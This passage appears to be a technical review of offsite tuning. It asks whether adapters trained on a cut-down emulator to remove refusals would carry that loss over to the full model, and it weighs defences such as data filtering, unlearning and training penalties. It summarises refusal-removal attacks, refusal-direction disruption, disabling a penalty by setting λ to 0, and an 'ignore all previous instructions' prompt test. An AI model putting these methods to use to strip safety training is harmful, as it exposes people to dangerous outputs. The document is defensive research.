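The results support the method more strongly than the theory. The score measures the gradients of the middle layers' own weights, which nobody trains. Yao and colleagues argue that keeping these gradients close to the full model's will also keep the adapter's gradients close, because an error signal has to pass through the middle layers to reach the bottom of the model. They tested one of their approximations by adding random noise to the middle of OPT-1.3B, and the estimated error stayed within 0.02 of the real one. They present this as a test of the gradient term, but the test compares errors, so it supports the other term.

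Removing the score also made little difference to accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, compressing the attention blocks without the score lowered the plug-in model's accuracy from 30.8% to 30.0%, a difference of four questions out of 500. On ARC-Challenge, the same change raised it from 27.6% to 28.9%. Much of the transfer seems to come from keeping enough of the original model, whichever rule selects the parts.

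A provider who makes the emulator worse at answering questions does not necessarily make it worse for training adapters, because the quality of its gradients does not fully track its accuracy. When Yao and colleagues gave the second term more weight in the attention blocks, the tuned emulator's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 29.2% to 26.0%, while the plug-in model's fell only from 31.6% to 30.2%.

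### Seventy billion weights

Offsite tuning has mostly been tested on small models, but a closely related method, LoRAM, works on models with 70 billion weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed it, in *Train Small, Infer Large*, for people who can run a large model but don't have the memory to train it, so it doesn't try to hide the original model. Otherwise the procedure follows offsite tuning, with a publisher in the provider's role.

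The publisher first prunes the model. In the main version, it keeps the first four and last two layers whole and removes attention heads and internal channels from the layers in between. It then trains the pruned model a little further on general text, a step that Zhang and colleagues call alignment. In this paper, alignment means bringing the pruned model's knowledge back into line with the original model's and is unrelated to safety. The user then trains LoRA matrices on the pruned model with their own data.

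These matrices are too small to fit the original, so they have to grow. The trained entries go back to the positions they would have had in the unpruned model, and zeros fill the positions that pruning removed. Suppose that a weight matrix has eight columns and pruning leaves three. The user learns a change to those three columns. The enlarged change has eight columns, five of them all zero, and adding it to the original matrix alters three columns and leaves the other five exactly as they were. All eight then take part when the model runs. (The paper's printed formula appears to put the change in the removed positions instead, which conflicts with its text.)

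For LLaMA-2-70B, pruning reduced 69 billion weights to 21.5 billion, a factor of 3.21. Zhang and colleagues also stored the pruned weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which brought the total memory saving to a factor of 12.84. They trained an adapter on the pruned model using OpenHermes, a large collection of instructions and answers. The adapter raised the full model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 52.0% to 57.2%. The obvious alternative for someone short of memory is ordinary LoRA training on the 13-billion-weight model in the same family, which scored 36.7%.

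The gains elsewhere were small. The average on six common-sense benchmarks rose from 68.7% to 69.1%, well within the reported margin of error. Zhang and colleagues did not give scores for direct LoRA training of LLaMA-2-70B on these tests, so it's hard to tell whether little of the adapter's improvement transferred or direct training would also have helped little.

For LLaMA-3.1-70B, LoRAM trained the adapter matrices on a pruned model with about a quarter of the original's weights. The untuned full model scored 75.28% on GSM8K. LoRAM raised this to 80.36%, and direct LoRA training on the full model with the same dataset raised it to 80.74%, so the matrices trained on the small model gave about 93% of the gain from direct training. This is one benchmark and one training set, but it is some evidence that transfer doesn't fade as models grow.

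Deleting parts of LLaMA-2-70B at random worked about as well on GSM8K (57.6%) as choosing them carefully, although careful pruning gave clearly better perplexity at this size. But when Zhang and colleagues cut the model down to 9.7 billion weights, performance on the downstream tests declined, especially in code generation.

In experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, skipping alignment led to higher perplexity with all four kinds of pruning. The standard recipe uses about 105 million tokens of web pages and mathematical text, but 13 million were enough for worthwhile gains on LLaMA-3.1-70B. Based on the derivation above, alignment probably works by bringing the small model's gradients closer to the large one's, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. The publisher does the alignment once, before knowing what any user will train.

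### Adapters from emulators that barely work

*EMLoC* suggests that an emulator can be useful for learning a task even if it fails at that task itself. Its experiments compressed an 8-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, so that training took only as much memory as a 2-billion-weight model would. After tuning, the emulator answered 4.0% of questions about web pages correctly. With the emulator's LoRA matrices added, the original model answered 79.6% correctly, compared with 87.4% after ordinary LoRA training.

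Most of that 79.6% is the original model's own ability, but results on larger models show how much the user's training added. With an emulator of about 5 billion weights, the method improved a 38-billion-weight model from 52.5% to 57.0% on questions about medical images and from 79.0% to 82.1% on web pages.

*EMLoC* also tries to remove the mismatch directly. If W is an original weight matrix, W_E its compressed version and Λ the change that the user trained, the method looks for a corrected change Λ_c such that, for every input x to which the user's change responds:

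x(W + Λ_c) = x(W_E + Λ)

Each corrected layer of the full model would then give the same output in those directions as the tuned emulator's layer did for the same input. In practice the method limits the size of the correction, because an unlimited one can outweigh what the user trained. The correction added 0.6 points on web pages and 0.1 on medical images, so the adapter evidently transfers despite most of the mismatch even without it.

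### The case for expecting harmful changes to transfer

These experiments taught models useful skills. The argument that harmful training would transfer in the same way is short:

1. Offsite tuning aims to make whatever the user trains work in the full model.
2. Nothing in its objective separates helpful changes from harmful ones.
3. Harmful changes should therefore transfer too.

Xiao and colleagues want the plug-in model to perform nearly as well as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and their definition of this aim doesn't restrict the dataset's contents. Replacing medical records with harmful requests and compliant answers in the derivation above changes the values of the two gradients but not the algebra.

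The methods for building emulators also don't distinguish harmful content from harmless content. Distillation compares the outputs of two stacks of layers. GradOT's score adds up changes in gradients and in error. LoRAM's alignment step rewards correct prediction of the next word. None of these penalizes carrying over a loss of refusals, so a provider who improves any of them will tend to improve transfer in general.

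The conclusion is still uncertain, because a method designed to work on every dataset may work on only some. It is a prediction based on the tasks researchers have tried, which include science questions, school maths and medical images. Refusing is a different kind of behaviour, and there is a specific reason it might be an exception.

### Whether the gradients agree on harmful requests

The provider makes the emulator resemble the full model on particular data. Xiao and colleagues distilled on general text, Zhang and colleagues aligned on web pages and mathematics, and Yao and colleagues measured gradients on ordinary questions. Harmful requests are probably rare in all of these datasets. The emulator's gradients could therefore match the full model's closely on everyday text but hardly at all on a request for help with a weapon. The adapter would then learn to comply when attached to the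 emulator, but the full model would still refuse.

The choice of data appears to matter. When Yao and colleagues computed their scores on Wikipedia text instead of the users' own tasks, the plug-in models did significantly worse. *EMLoC* reports a similar result with its usual compression method. An emulator built from task data led to a score of 79.6% on web pages, compared with 74.6% for one built from general image captions and then trained further. With a different compression method, though, the general data did slightly better on the same test (78.7% against 76.6%).

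If compression has removed the emulator's refusals, it already answers harmful requests and learns little from examples of compliance. Its gradient on those examples would then mostly reflect the wording and content of the answers, while the full model's gradient would also point towards giving up refusals. The cosine similarity between the two gradients could therefore be low even if the emulator handles ordinary tasks well.

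This objection is serious, but the same experiments give reasons to doubt that it would protect a provider. Yao and colleagues obtained their best results, better even than with the users' own data, using questions from three datasets that were not among their eight test benchmarks. Gradient agreement therefore extends to data that the provider never used, at least from one kind of question to another. LoRAM's training on instructions and answers also transferred, although its alignment had used web pages and mathematics. Harmful requests are further from ordinary text in subject, but they use the same language and often draw on the same chemistry or programming as harmless ones.

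Removing refusals may also require a smaller change from the adapter than teaching a skill does. To improve answers to science questions, the adapter may need to carry new information, but to get harmful answers it only has to make the full model more likely to answer, because that model already has the knowledge. Earlier experiments on ordinary fine-tuning removed refusals with as few as ten examples, which suggests that the necessary change is small. If so, a modest cosine over enough steps might be sufficient. The user couldn't see the adapter's effect on the full model during training, but could submit an adapter and see how the served model responds.

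Harmful transfer looks more likely than not when the emulator still refuses, and much less certain when it doesn't. The provider can check either case directly because it holds both models. Using a set of harmful requests with compliant answers, it can compute the adapter's gradient on the emulator and on the full model, then compare the cosine between the two gradients with the cosine for ordinary tasks. It would need to repeat the comparison partway through a trial training run, because the angle at the start describes only the first step. This should take modest compute. Yao and colleagues' gradient calculations on 1,500 examples took 8 minutes for OPT-1.3B and 97 minutes for LLaMA-7B on a single processor. A high cosine would be a clear warning, though a low one would not prove that the emulator was safe to release.

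## Whether the loss of refusals carries over to the full model

No published experiment appears to test directly whether the loss of refusals carries over to the full model. A direct test would train an adapter on the emulator of a safety-trained model until the emulator stopped refusing, plug the adapter into the full model and count how often that model still refused. Xiao and colleagues could not have run this test on GPT-2, OPT or BLOOM, because those models had not been trained to refuse. Later work has mostly pursued the two goals that Yao and colleagues set out, protecting the provider's model and preserving the quality of the tuned one. The misuse discussed in *LLEOT* (Zhong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is misuse of the ability left in the emulator. The remedy proposed there makes the emulator worse at its tasks but keeps its gradients useful, which would help someone train a harmful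 adapter just as much as a harmless one.

The nearest evidence comes from researchers who moved safety-related adapters between models for other purposes, and from studies of which layers produce refusals.

### Adapters moved between models

Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, trained small adapters on one model, the donor, and made them work in another, the recipient, without training the recipient at all. Their adapters leave the weights alone. At every second layer, they alter the activations, which are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The two models may use lists of different lengths, so the researchers ran 1,030 ordinary prompts through both and fitted linear maps between corresponding layers. If h is an activation in the recipient, the transferred adapter changes it to:

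h′ = h + Q Δ(P h)

P converts h into the donor's format, Δ is the change the adapter would make in the donor, and Q converts that change back.

To test the loss of refusals, the team moved adapters among chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and into Phi-4-mini and OLMo 2. Most recipients had attack success rates below 10% before the transfer, and many ended up between 20% and 80%. Adapters from Qwen2.5-7B transferred best, with average rates in the other models of 41.2% on AdvBench and 46.9% on HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. The highest rates, 80.7% and 81.5%, were in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Transfer usually worked better within a family, and no adapter from another model had much effect on Gemma-2-2B.

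The maps were built from prompts with everyday questions and writing tasks, such as drafting an invitation to a book club, yet they carried over a change that matters only for harmful requests. This weakens the hope that an emulator would fail to pass on such a change because the provider matches it to the full model only on ordinary text.

Other adapters, trained on common-sense reasoning or invented facts, improved the donor modestly and the recipients barely or not at all. The researchers note that their method is less useful when an adapter has little effect on the donor. An adapter that removes refusals has a large effect on the donor, even though it adds less than 0.04% to the model's parameters.

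Gemma-2-2B's resistance is probably due to a failure of transfer, because its refusals do not seem unusually robust. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that directly fine-tuning a Gemma model of the same size and generation, using LoRA and ten harmful examples, raised the attack success rate above 70% on all three test sets. Some part of the conversion between models apparently failed for Gemma, and offsite tuning requires much less conversion.

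### From a small model to a larger one

Llama-3.2-3B has activations of 3,072 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096, so the pair of maps for a single layer contains about 25 million numbers. An emulator made by dropping layers is as wide as the full model, so the provider can insert the adapter unchanged, without P and Q. In this respect, offsite tuning should transfer changes more reliably than *Command-V*.

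It may be less reliable in two other respects. The *Command-V* adapters act throughout the model, including its middle, while the original offsite adapter sits only at the two ends. Offsite tuning also always transfers from a smaller model to a larger one, and the recipients that lost their refusals most easily in *Command-V* were the two smallest, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the next smallest was Gemma-2-2B.

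The same study includes a clear case of transfer from a smaller model to a larger one, although the adapter strengthened refusals. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained adapters on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to resist harmful requests hidden in elaborate stories and role play, then moved each adapter to the other model.

| | Recipient: Llama-3.1-8B (adapter from 3B) | Recipient: Llama-3.2-3B (adapter from 8B) |
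|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no adapter | 36.85% | 31.30% |
| With the transferred adapter | 20.40% | 16.4% |
| With an adapter trained on the recipient | 28.55% | 12.20% |
| Harmless requests refused, no adapter | 1.36% | 3.17% |
| With the transferred adapter | 4.52% | 14.48% |
| With an adapter trained on the recipient | 2.26% | 8.60% |

The adapter transferred from the 3B model protected the 8B model better than an adapter trained on the 8B model itself. The directly trained adapter had reached 21.05% partway through training, so the final scores make the gap between the two look larger than it was. A change in safety behaviour can therefore pass from a small model to a larger one, although the transferred adapter also made the larger model refuse more harmless requests that resembled attacks, 10 out of 221 instead of 3.

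Removing refusals may transfer more easily than adding them. In the team's tests between models with dissimilar designs, stronger refusals and step-by-step reasoning transferred less well, while some of the adapters that removed refusals still worked. But this comparison covers differences in design, and the published averages combine transfers to larger models with transfers to smaller ones.

Attacks fitted to a small model can also fail on a larger one. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks, including a string of characters optimised by a program to defeat refusals. On Gemma-2-2B, the string cut the share of safe answers on AdvBench from 100% to 51%. On Gemma-2-27B, a string optimised on another member of the family cut it only from 99.8% to 95.2%. This evidence is indirect, because such a string exploits quirks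 of one model and changes no weights, and because the two Gemma models are separate models, while an emulator is a cut-down copy of the full one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an attack that works on the emulator will work on the full model.

### Adding an adapter to weights it was not trained with

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, moved a safety adapter between models of the same size and design. They took a safety-trained model and a deliberately weakened copy, and trained LoRA matrices that made the weakened copy behave safely again. They then kept the matrices from the most relevant layers and added them to other copies of the model, which they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. For each selected layer, the added change was:

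ΔW = α ΔW_safe

The number α sets the strength of the change. It starts at 1, and a few examples are enough to adjust it for each target model.

Across five models and four tasks, the ordinary fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from 32.21% to 39.91%. The safety adapter lowered it to 28.44%, and accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. The effect ranged from 4.4 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

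In offsite tuning, the provider inserts the adapter without adjusting it, which corresponds to leaving α at 1. Wang, Kou and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 36.0% without adjustment and to 34.6% with it, so about nine-tenths of the improvement needed no adjustment.

The recipient models had the same number of layers as the model the adapter was trained on, so *SafeGene* can't show what happens when an adapter moves from a 20-layer emulator to a 48-layer model. It does show that an adapter can still change refusals when it is added to a model whose weights have been altered by other training.

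### Whether the outer layers can reach the refusals

If refusals depend on the network's middle layers, the original form of offsite tuning might protect them by accident, because the user never trains those layers.

Two studies suggest that refusals do depend on the middle layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, in the model families it covers, the weights that carry refusals from a safety-trained model to the pretrained model it came from are mostly feed-forward weights, concentrated in the middle layers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) rescaled one layer at a time and measured the change in the number of refusals. In Llama 3, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, it identified layer 13 as especially sensitive. It tested only layers 11 and above, on the grounds that earlier layers lack safety awareness.

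A middle that still carries refusals does not guarantee that the whole model will refuse. Let B be the bottom adapter layers, M the middle and T the top adapter layers. The model's output for an input x is then:

output = T(M(B(x)))

Offsite tuning leaves M unchanged but alters its input and how later layers use its output. A trained B could represent a harmful request in a way that no longer triggers a refusal in M, or a trained T could stop responding to M's refusal signal. Either change would be enough to prevent a refusal, though it might be hard to learn.

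Research on the form of this signal makes both routes more plausible. Guo and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) as evidence that refusal is linearly separable from the other content of a model's activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in an activation. If one such pattern largely controls refusal, the adapter has to disrupt only that pattern and can leave the rest of the middle's computation intact. The full model's knowledge would then remain available for a harmful answer.

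*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested whether freezing the layers that carry refusals protects refusals from harmful fine-tuning. In six safety-trained models from four families, the researchers froze every layer up to the depth where refusal seemed to be located and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmful examples. Refusals fell almost to zero in all six. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the damage from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. After harmful fine-tuning, a linear boundary could still separate the model's activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones, so the model apparently still distinguished the two but no longer acted on the difference.

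This is the strongest evidence that an intact middle offers limited protection, but the experiment differs from offsite tuning. It froze layers 0 to 17 and left the other 14 trainable. With the original offsite layout, the user of a 32-layer model could train only layers 0, 1, 30 and 31, so the layers to which the damage moved would be frozen. Two layers at the top may be too few, or come too late, to turn a refusal into a useful answer. However, the offsite user can also train the bottom two layers, which this experiment froze. The result makes the route through T more credible but doesn't test the route through B.

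Dropping layers also makes it harder to predict whether the loss of refusals would carry over. Suppose a provider took Xiao and colleagues' recipe for OPT-6.7B, which cuts the 28 middle layers to 18, and applied it to a Llama model of the same depth. The emulator would keep layer 13 but lose layer 15, so the user would train the adapter against only part of whatever produces refusals. The rest would return when the provider assembled the plug-in model, and the adapter might not get around the complete version.

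Some later methods don't limit training to the ends of the model. *ScaleOT* selects which layers to train, and these could include some that refusals depend on. *EMLoC* and LoRAM train changes to the middle layers as well. These designs would lose any protection that comes from keeping the adapter at the ends.

### How much weight to give the report that LoRA falls short

Guo and colleagues studied a way to remove refusals by fine-tuning on harmless data. They retrained all the weights of their open models because, in preliminary experiments, LoRA was "insufficient to modify refusal behaviors in certain models". If that were true in general, a provider could accept only LoRA adapters and worry much less about the loss of refusals.

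The report is weak evidence for such a rule because it gives no figures, does not name the models, and concerns one unusual kind of training data. LoRA has worked well with openly harmful data. In *RefusalGuard*, ten harmful examples caused a severe loss of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen-14B and Gemma-2-2B. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested adapters that people had published online, including two made specifically to remove refusals. Before any repair, models with those two adapters gave harmful answers about 78% and 80% of the time.

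Guo and colleagues also tried their own method on three commercial models through the providers' fine-tuning services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 99.6% to 54.0%. The researchers say these services may use a method like LoRA, but the providers do not disclose whether they do. The researchers also trained these models on the full dataset, whereas they trained the open models on 1,000 examples. The drop is therefore at most weak evidence that small updates can reduce safe answers even when the training data is harmless.

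The stronger reason for caution is that offsite tuning restricts where the user can apply LoRA. In ordinary fine-tuning, someone with the whole model can add the matrices to any layer, but an offsite user in the original layout can add them only to the four outer layers. The successes in *RefusalGuard* therefore don't show that LoRA in those four layers could remove refusals. But if the provider lets the user train the outer layers in full, any weakness of LoRA won't protect the model.

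The evidence suggests that the loss of refusals is likely to carry over to the full model when the adapter reaches the middle layers and the emulator still refuses. If the adapter is confined to two layers at each end, the loss may or may not carry over, so a provider would be unwise to treat that layout as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

### The missing experiment

A researcher could run the experiment on open models, playing both provider and user. Gemma's resistance in *Command-V* shows that results from one model family may not apply to another, so the experiment should include at least three families. At least one should offer models of very different sizes, such as 8 billion and 70 billion weights, to show whether transfer changes with scale. Each full model would need several emulators, from lightly to heavily compressed, only some of which still refuse harmful requests.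 The adapters should include complete outer layers, LoRA matrices in those layers, and an arrangement that also reaches the middle layers.

Xiao and colleagues compared four scores on ordinary tasks. Those scores are a good start, and three more would help explain the result.

| Model to test for refusals | What the comparison would establish |
|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | The starting point |
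| Emulator with the harmful adapter | Whether the training removed the emulator's refusals |
| Full model with the same adapter | Whether the loss carried over |
| Full model, all layers trained on the harmful data | The most that this data can do |
| Full model, only the outer layers trained on the harmful data | Whether the outer layers can remove refusals at all |
| Full model with an adapter trained on harmless data | Whether an honest user could cause the loss |
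| Full model with random changes of the same size | Whether damage of any kind would have the same effect |

Training the outer layers directly on the full model is the most informative addition, because it distinguishes two reasons the attack might fail. If that model still refuses, training the outer layers cannot remove the refusals, and even a perfect emulator would not help an attacker who can train only those layers. If it stops refusing but the plug-in model does not, training the outer layers is sufficient, but training them with the emulator moved them in the wrong direction. A provider could rely somewhat more on the protection in the first case, since a better emulator would weaken it in the second.

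Where direct training does remove refusals, the attack success rates give a simple measure of transfer:

carry-over = (plug-in − untuned) / (directly trained outer layers − untuned)

Suppose the untuned model answers 5% of harmful requests, the plug-in model 55% and the directly trained model 85%. The carry-over is 50/80, or about 63%. LoRAM's 93% on school maths, calculated in much the same way, would be a natural comparison. If harmful training carried over far less than useful skills on the same emulator, refusals would be an exception to the general pattern.

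The researcher should choose the training settings based on how the emulator behaves, as Xiao and colleagues did. A second version of the test should let the attacker submit a few adapters in turn and query the results.

The experiment should report the rate of harmful answers after tuning, accuracy on normal tasks, and a grade for how much real help each harmful answer gives. Attack success rate alone would not be enough, since some recipient models in *Command-V* produced incoherent text after transfer. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning, reports the first two measures together.

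It should also use more than one judge. In *SafeGene*, one automated judge marked about 43% of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful requests as successful attacks. A different judge, given a sample from the same test sets, marked only 80 of 2,400, or about 3%. The safety adapter helped according to both judges, so comparisons within the experiment could be sound even if the absolute rates were not. But a provider deciding whether a plug-in model is safe enough to serve needs the absolute rate, and people would have to read a sample of the answers to estimate it.

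## Designing an emulator that is less useful for harm

Instead of releasing a plain cut-down copy of the model, the provider can try to design an emulator that is less helpful to someone who wants harmful answers from it, and less suitable for training an adapter that removes the full model's refusals. Of the designs discussed here, researchers have tested only stronger compression on emulators, and they measured ordinary tasks, not harmful ones. The results for the other designs come from complete models, so applying them to offsite tuning is an inference.

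### Compressing harder

The simplest design removes more of the model, which weakens the emulator at everything and, past some point, also makes the adapters trained on it worse. GradOT reduces this loss in adapter quality by looking for compression that raises the emulator's error without disturbing its gradients. Its scoring rule relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it is least reliable when a provider compresses drastically. For that reason, Yao and colleagues always keep the strongest 5% of the patterns in each attention matrix, regardless of their scores.

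A provider could also aim the damage. Both parts of GradOT's score use the same sample questions, but nothing in the mathematics requires that. The provider could compute the part that protects gradients on ordinary questions and the part that rewards a larger error on hazardous ones:

score(δ) = ‖H_ordinary δ‖₁ − λ (g_hazardous · δ)

The lowest scores would then go to compression that degrades the emulator's answers about dangerous subjects without impairing training on other subjects. There appears to be no published test of this suggested variant. Even if it worked, a user might restore the lost knowledge by retraining the emulator. It would also do little to prevent harmful adapters, since the emulator's gradients would still be useful for training them.

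### Filtering the training data

A provider mainly worried about one subject can remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material relevant to biological weapons. Their filter searches each document for technical terms from a list. More than 90% of the documents contain few enough of these terms to be kept without further checks. The stricter version discards all the rest. The milder version uses a small classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

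The researchers then attacked the models as someone holding the weights could, by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, and they did no worse on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Harmless fine-tuning matters just as much here, because every offsite user does some. Training on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous material, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

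This is the strongest evidence for any of the designs, but it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and a determined user could use far more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the datasets and tests they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models can also use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood the prompt and fine-tuning together.

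Filtering also seems to limit a model's knowledge but not its tendency to help with harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and these models were not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can develop a tendency to help with harm without any particular document. An emulator made from a filtered model might therefore have little information about pathogens but still write a convincing fraudulent email.

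The main drawback for offsite tuning is that the provider has to filter the full model's training data, because the emulator's layers are mostly copies and already contain what the full model learned. A provider of medical or biological services may not want its model to lose the knowledge that filtering removes. The stricter filter also discarded about 8% of all documents, since it was deliberately designed to remove too much rather than too little. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could give trusted users the missing knowledge through a database that the model searches.

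Filtering only the text used to distil the emulator would take far fewer resources. But the copied layers would then change only through distillation, and a related experiment suggests that distillation may not change them enough.

### Unlearning, then distilling into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster, because its weights still held the ability even though its outputs no longer showed it.

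A third model started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference came from the starting weights. An emulator made by dropping layers starts from the original weights, so distilling it on clean text would probably leave much of the hazardous knowledge easy to recover.

The result also suggests a remedy for a provider that can't retrain its full model on filtered data. The provider can apply an unlearning method, which trains the model further to suppress a chosen ability, and then train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues did this with three unlearning methods. After up to 500 steps of retraining on the forgotten material, the fresh networks had recovered less of it than the models that had only undergone unlearning.

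Starting from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights partway:

θ = (1 − α) θₛ + α β N

Here θₛ stands for the unlearned weights, N for random numbers, α for the extent of the damage and β for the scale of the randomness. The network is unchanged when α is 0 and entirely random when α and β are both 1. The provider then distils the damaged network until it behaves like the unlearned model. More damage takes more computation to repair and leaves less for an attacker to recover. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining would need.

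Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting multiplication while keeping addition. Lee and colleagues also report better resistance on WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions too. Still, an attack of 500 steps is short compared with one of 10,000.

Some tests of unlearning are weaker still because they measure only resistance to prompts. *DUET* (2026) trains a student model to withhold a subject by imitating a teacher that is prompted to do so. Adding an instruction to ignore all previous ones raised the teacher's score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. The prompt had little effect on the student because the behavior had been trained into its weights. A user who holds an emulator can retrain those weights, so resistance to prompts is little evidence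 that an emulator would withstand harmful fine-tuning.

The provider could apply the method when distilling the middle layers for offsite tuning. It would start from random or partly randomised layers instead of copied ones, and train them to reproduce the output of middle layers that have undergone unlearning. The adapter layers at each end would have to remain exact copies, or they would not fit the full model when the user returned them. Any hazardous knowledge in them would therefore stay.

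Distillation can take too much compute for larger models, even when it starts from copied layers. Unlearning can also damage skills the provider wants to keep. In the arithmetic experiment, the model got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right after one method and 62% after another. A fresh middle with gaps like these could give poorer gradients on harmless tasks, which would leave users with worse adapters. But poorer gradients on the forgotten subject would be useful, because harmful training on it might then carry over less to the full model.

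### Hardening the weights

Other methods leave the knowledge in place and are meant to make safety training hard to undo. Vaccine slightly disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, so that later changes should have less effect. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and optimizes the weights to stay safe afterwards.

The results so far are poor. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026), five models were fine-tuned for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. They answered 96–97% of harmful test requests without protection and 86–89% with Vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues report that, in earlier work, existing methods of this kind were consistently undone within several hundred training steps. They left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly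 and made models less fluent.

Several hundred steps are no real obstacle to someone who holds the weights, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more. A provider also can't count on hardening to protect honest users, since fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. All these tests used complete models, so a provider that hardened its full model and then dropped half the layers would have to test the emulator again.

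### Why penalties on training don't work offsite

Defences that change the fine-tuning procedure itself do much better. Two methods from 2026 show how they work and what they require.

*RefusalGuard* starts from the finding that refusals depend on a few directions in a model's activations. It adds a penalty for moving along them:

loss = task error + λ ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the trained change, h′ is the same activation afterwards, and P keeps only the part that lies along the refusal directions. The model can still learn in every other direction. After training with the penalty on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 70.5% after ordinary LoRA training. But accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, was also lower with the penalty, at 67% compared with 76% with LoRA.

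Goel and colleagues penalise any drift from the original model's answers, and make the penalty heavier when the training data looks dangerous:

loss = (1 − β) × task error + β × drift

For each batch of examples, a small classifier or a second language model estimates the risk, and β rises with the estimate. If β could range from 0.1 to 0.9, a harmless batch would count almost entirely towards learning the task, and a plainly harmful one almost entirely towards keeping the model close to its starting state. On the test where Vaccine barely helped, this method kept attack success between 1.7% and 9.1%.

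Both methods assume that whoever wants the defence also runs the training. In offsite tuning, the user trains on their own machine and can delete the penalty by changing one line of code, such as setting λ to 0 in *RefusalGuard*, which removes the protection entirely. The second method's risk estimate also has to come from the training data or the model's answers to it, and the provider sees neither.

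*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that its defence "requires provider control over adaptation". The defence adds eight harmful prompts, each with a fixed refusal, to every training update. Over 600 updates on harmful data, it cut the average attack success rate on malicious-code requests from 95% to 23%.

A provider could still build such a penalty into the training software it sends with the emulator. This might protect honest users who don't know their data contains harmful text, as long as the emulator still refuses and its refusal directions resemble the full model's. But losing nine points of accuracy would give even an honest user a reason to switch the penalty off.

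### Should the emulator refuse at all?

If the emulator refuses harmful requests, harmful fine-tuning can train the adapter to remove those refusals, and that change may carry over to the full model. An emulator that already complies would leave the adapter less to learn, but the provider would have given the customer a working model with no safeguards.

Good evidence supports the idea that a model can't easily learn compliance it already has. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to defend hosted fine-tuning. The provider first trains a LoRA adapter on harmful requests with compliant answers, which makes the model answer almost anything. The provider attaches this adapter, the buffer, while the user's own adapter trains on the user's data, then removes the buffer, and the original refusals come back.

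The explanation lies in the gradients, because a model that already gives harmful answers makes few errors on harmful examples and has little to correct. Ham and colleagues measured how far the gradients pointed against a "safety direction", which they took from the weight changes that safety training produces. For each layer the score is:

S = average of (g · v) / ‖v‖

where g is the gradient for one example, v is the safety direction, and a negative score means that training on the example would weaken safety. In the ordinary safety-trained model, harmful examples and harmless maths problems both gave negative scores. With the model jailbroken, both scores were close to zero. The gradients for maths stayed about as large as before in the later layers, so the model could still learn the user's task.

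In the main experiment, a tenth of the user's data was harmful and the rest was school maths. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 75.2% of test requests. Attaching the buffer during training reduced this to 18.0% and raised accuracy on maths from 68.4% to 75.4%. The full method also repairs the model after training by merging in a second adapter that strengthens refusals, which reduced harmful answers to 8.4%. Security Vector, an earlier method based on the same principle, reached 21.7%.

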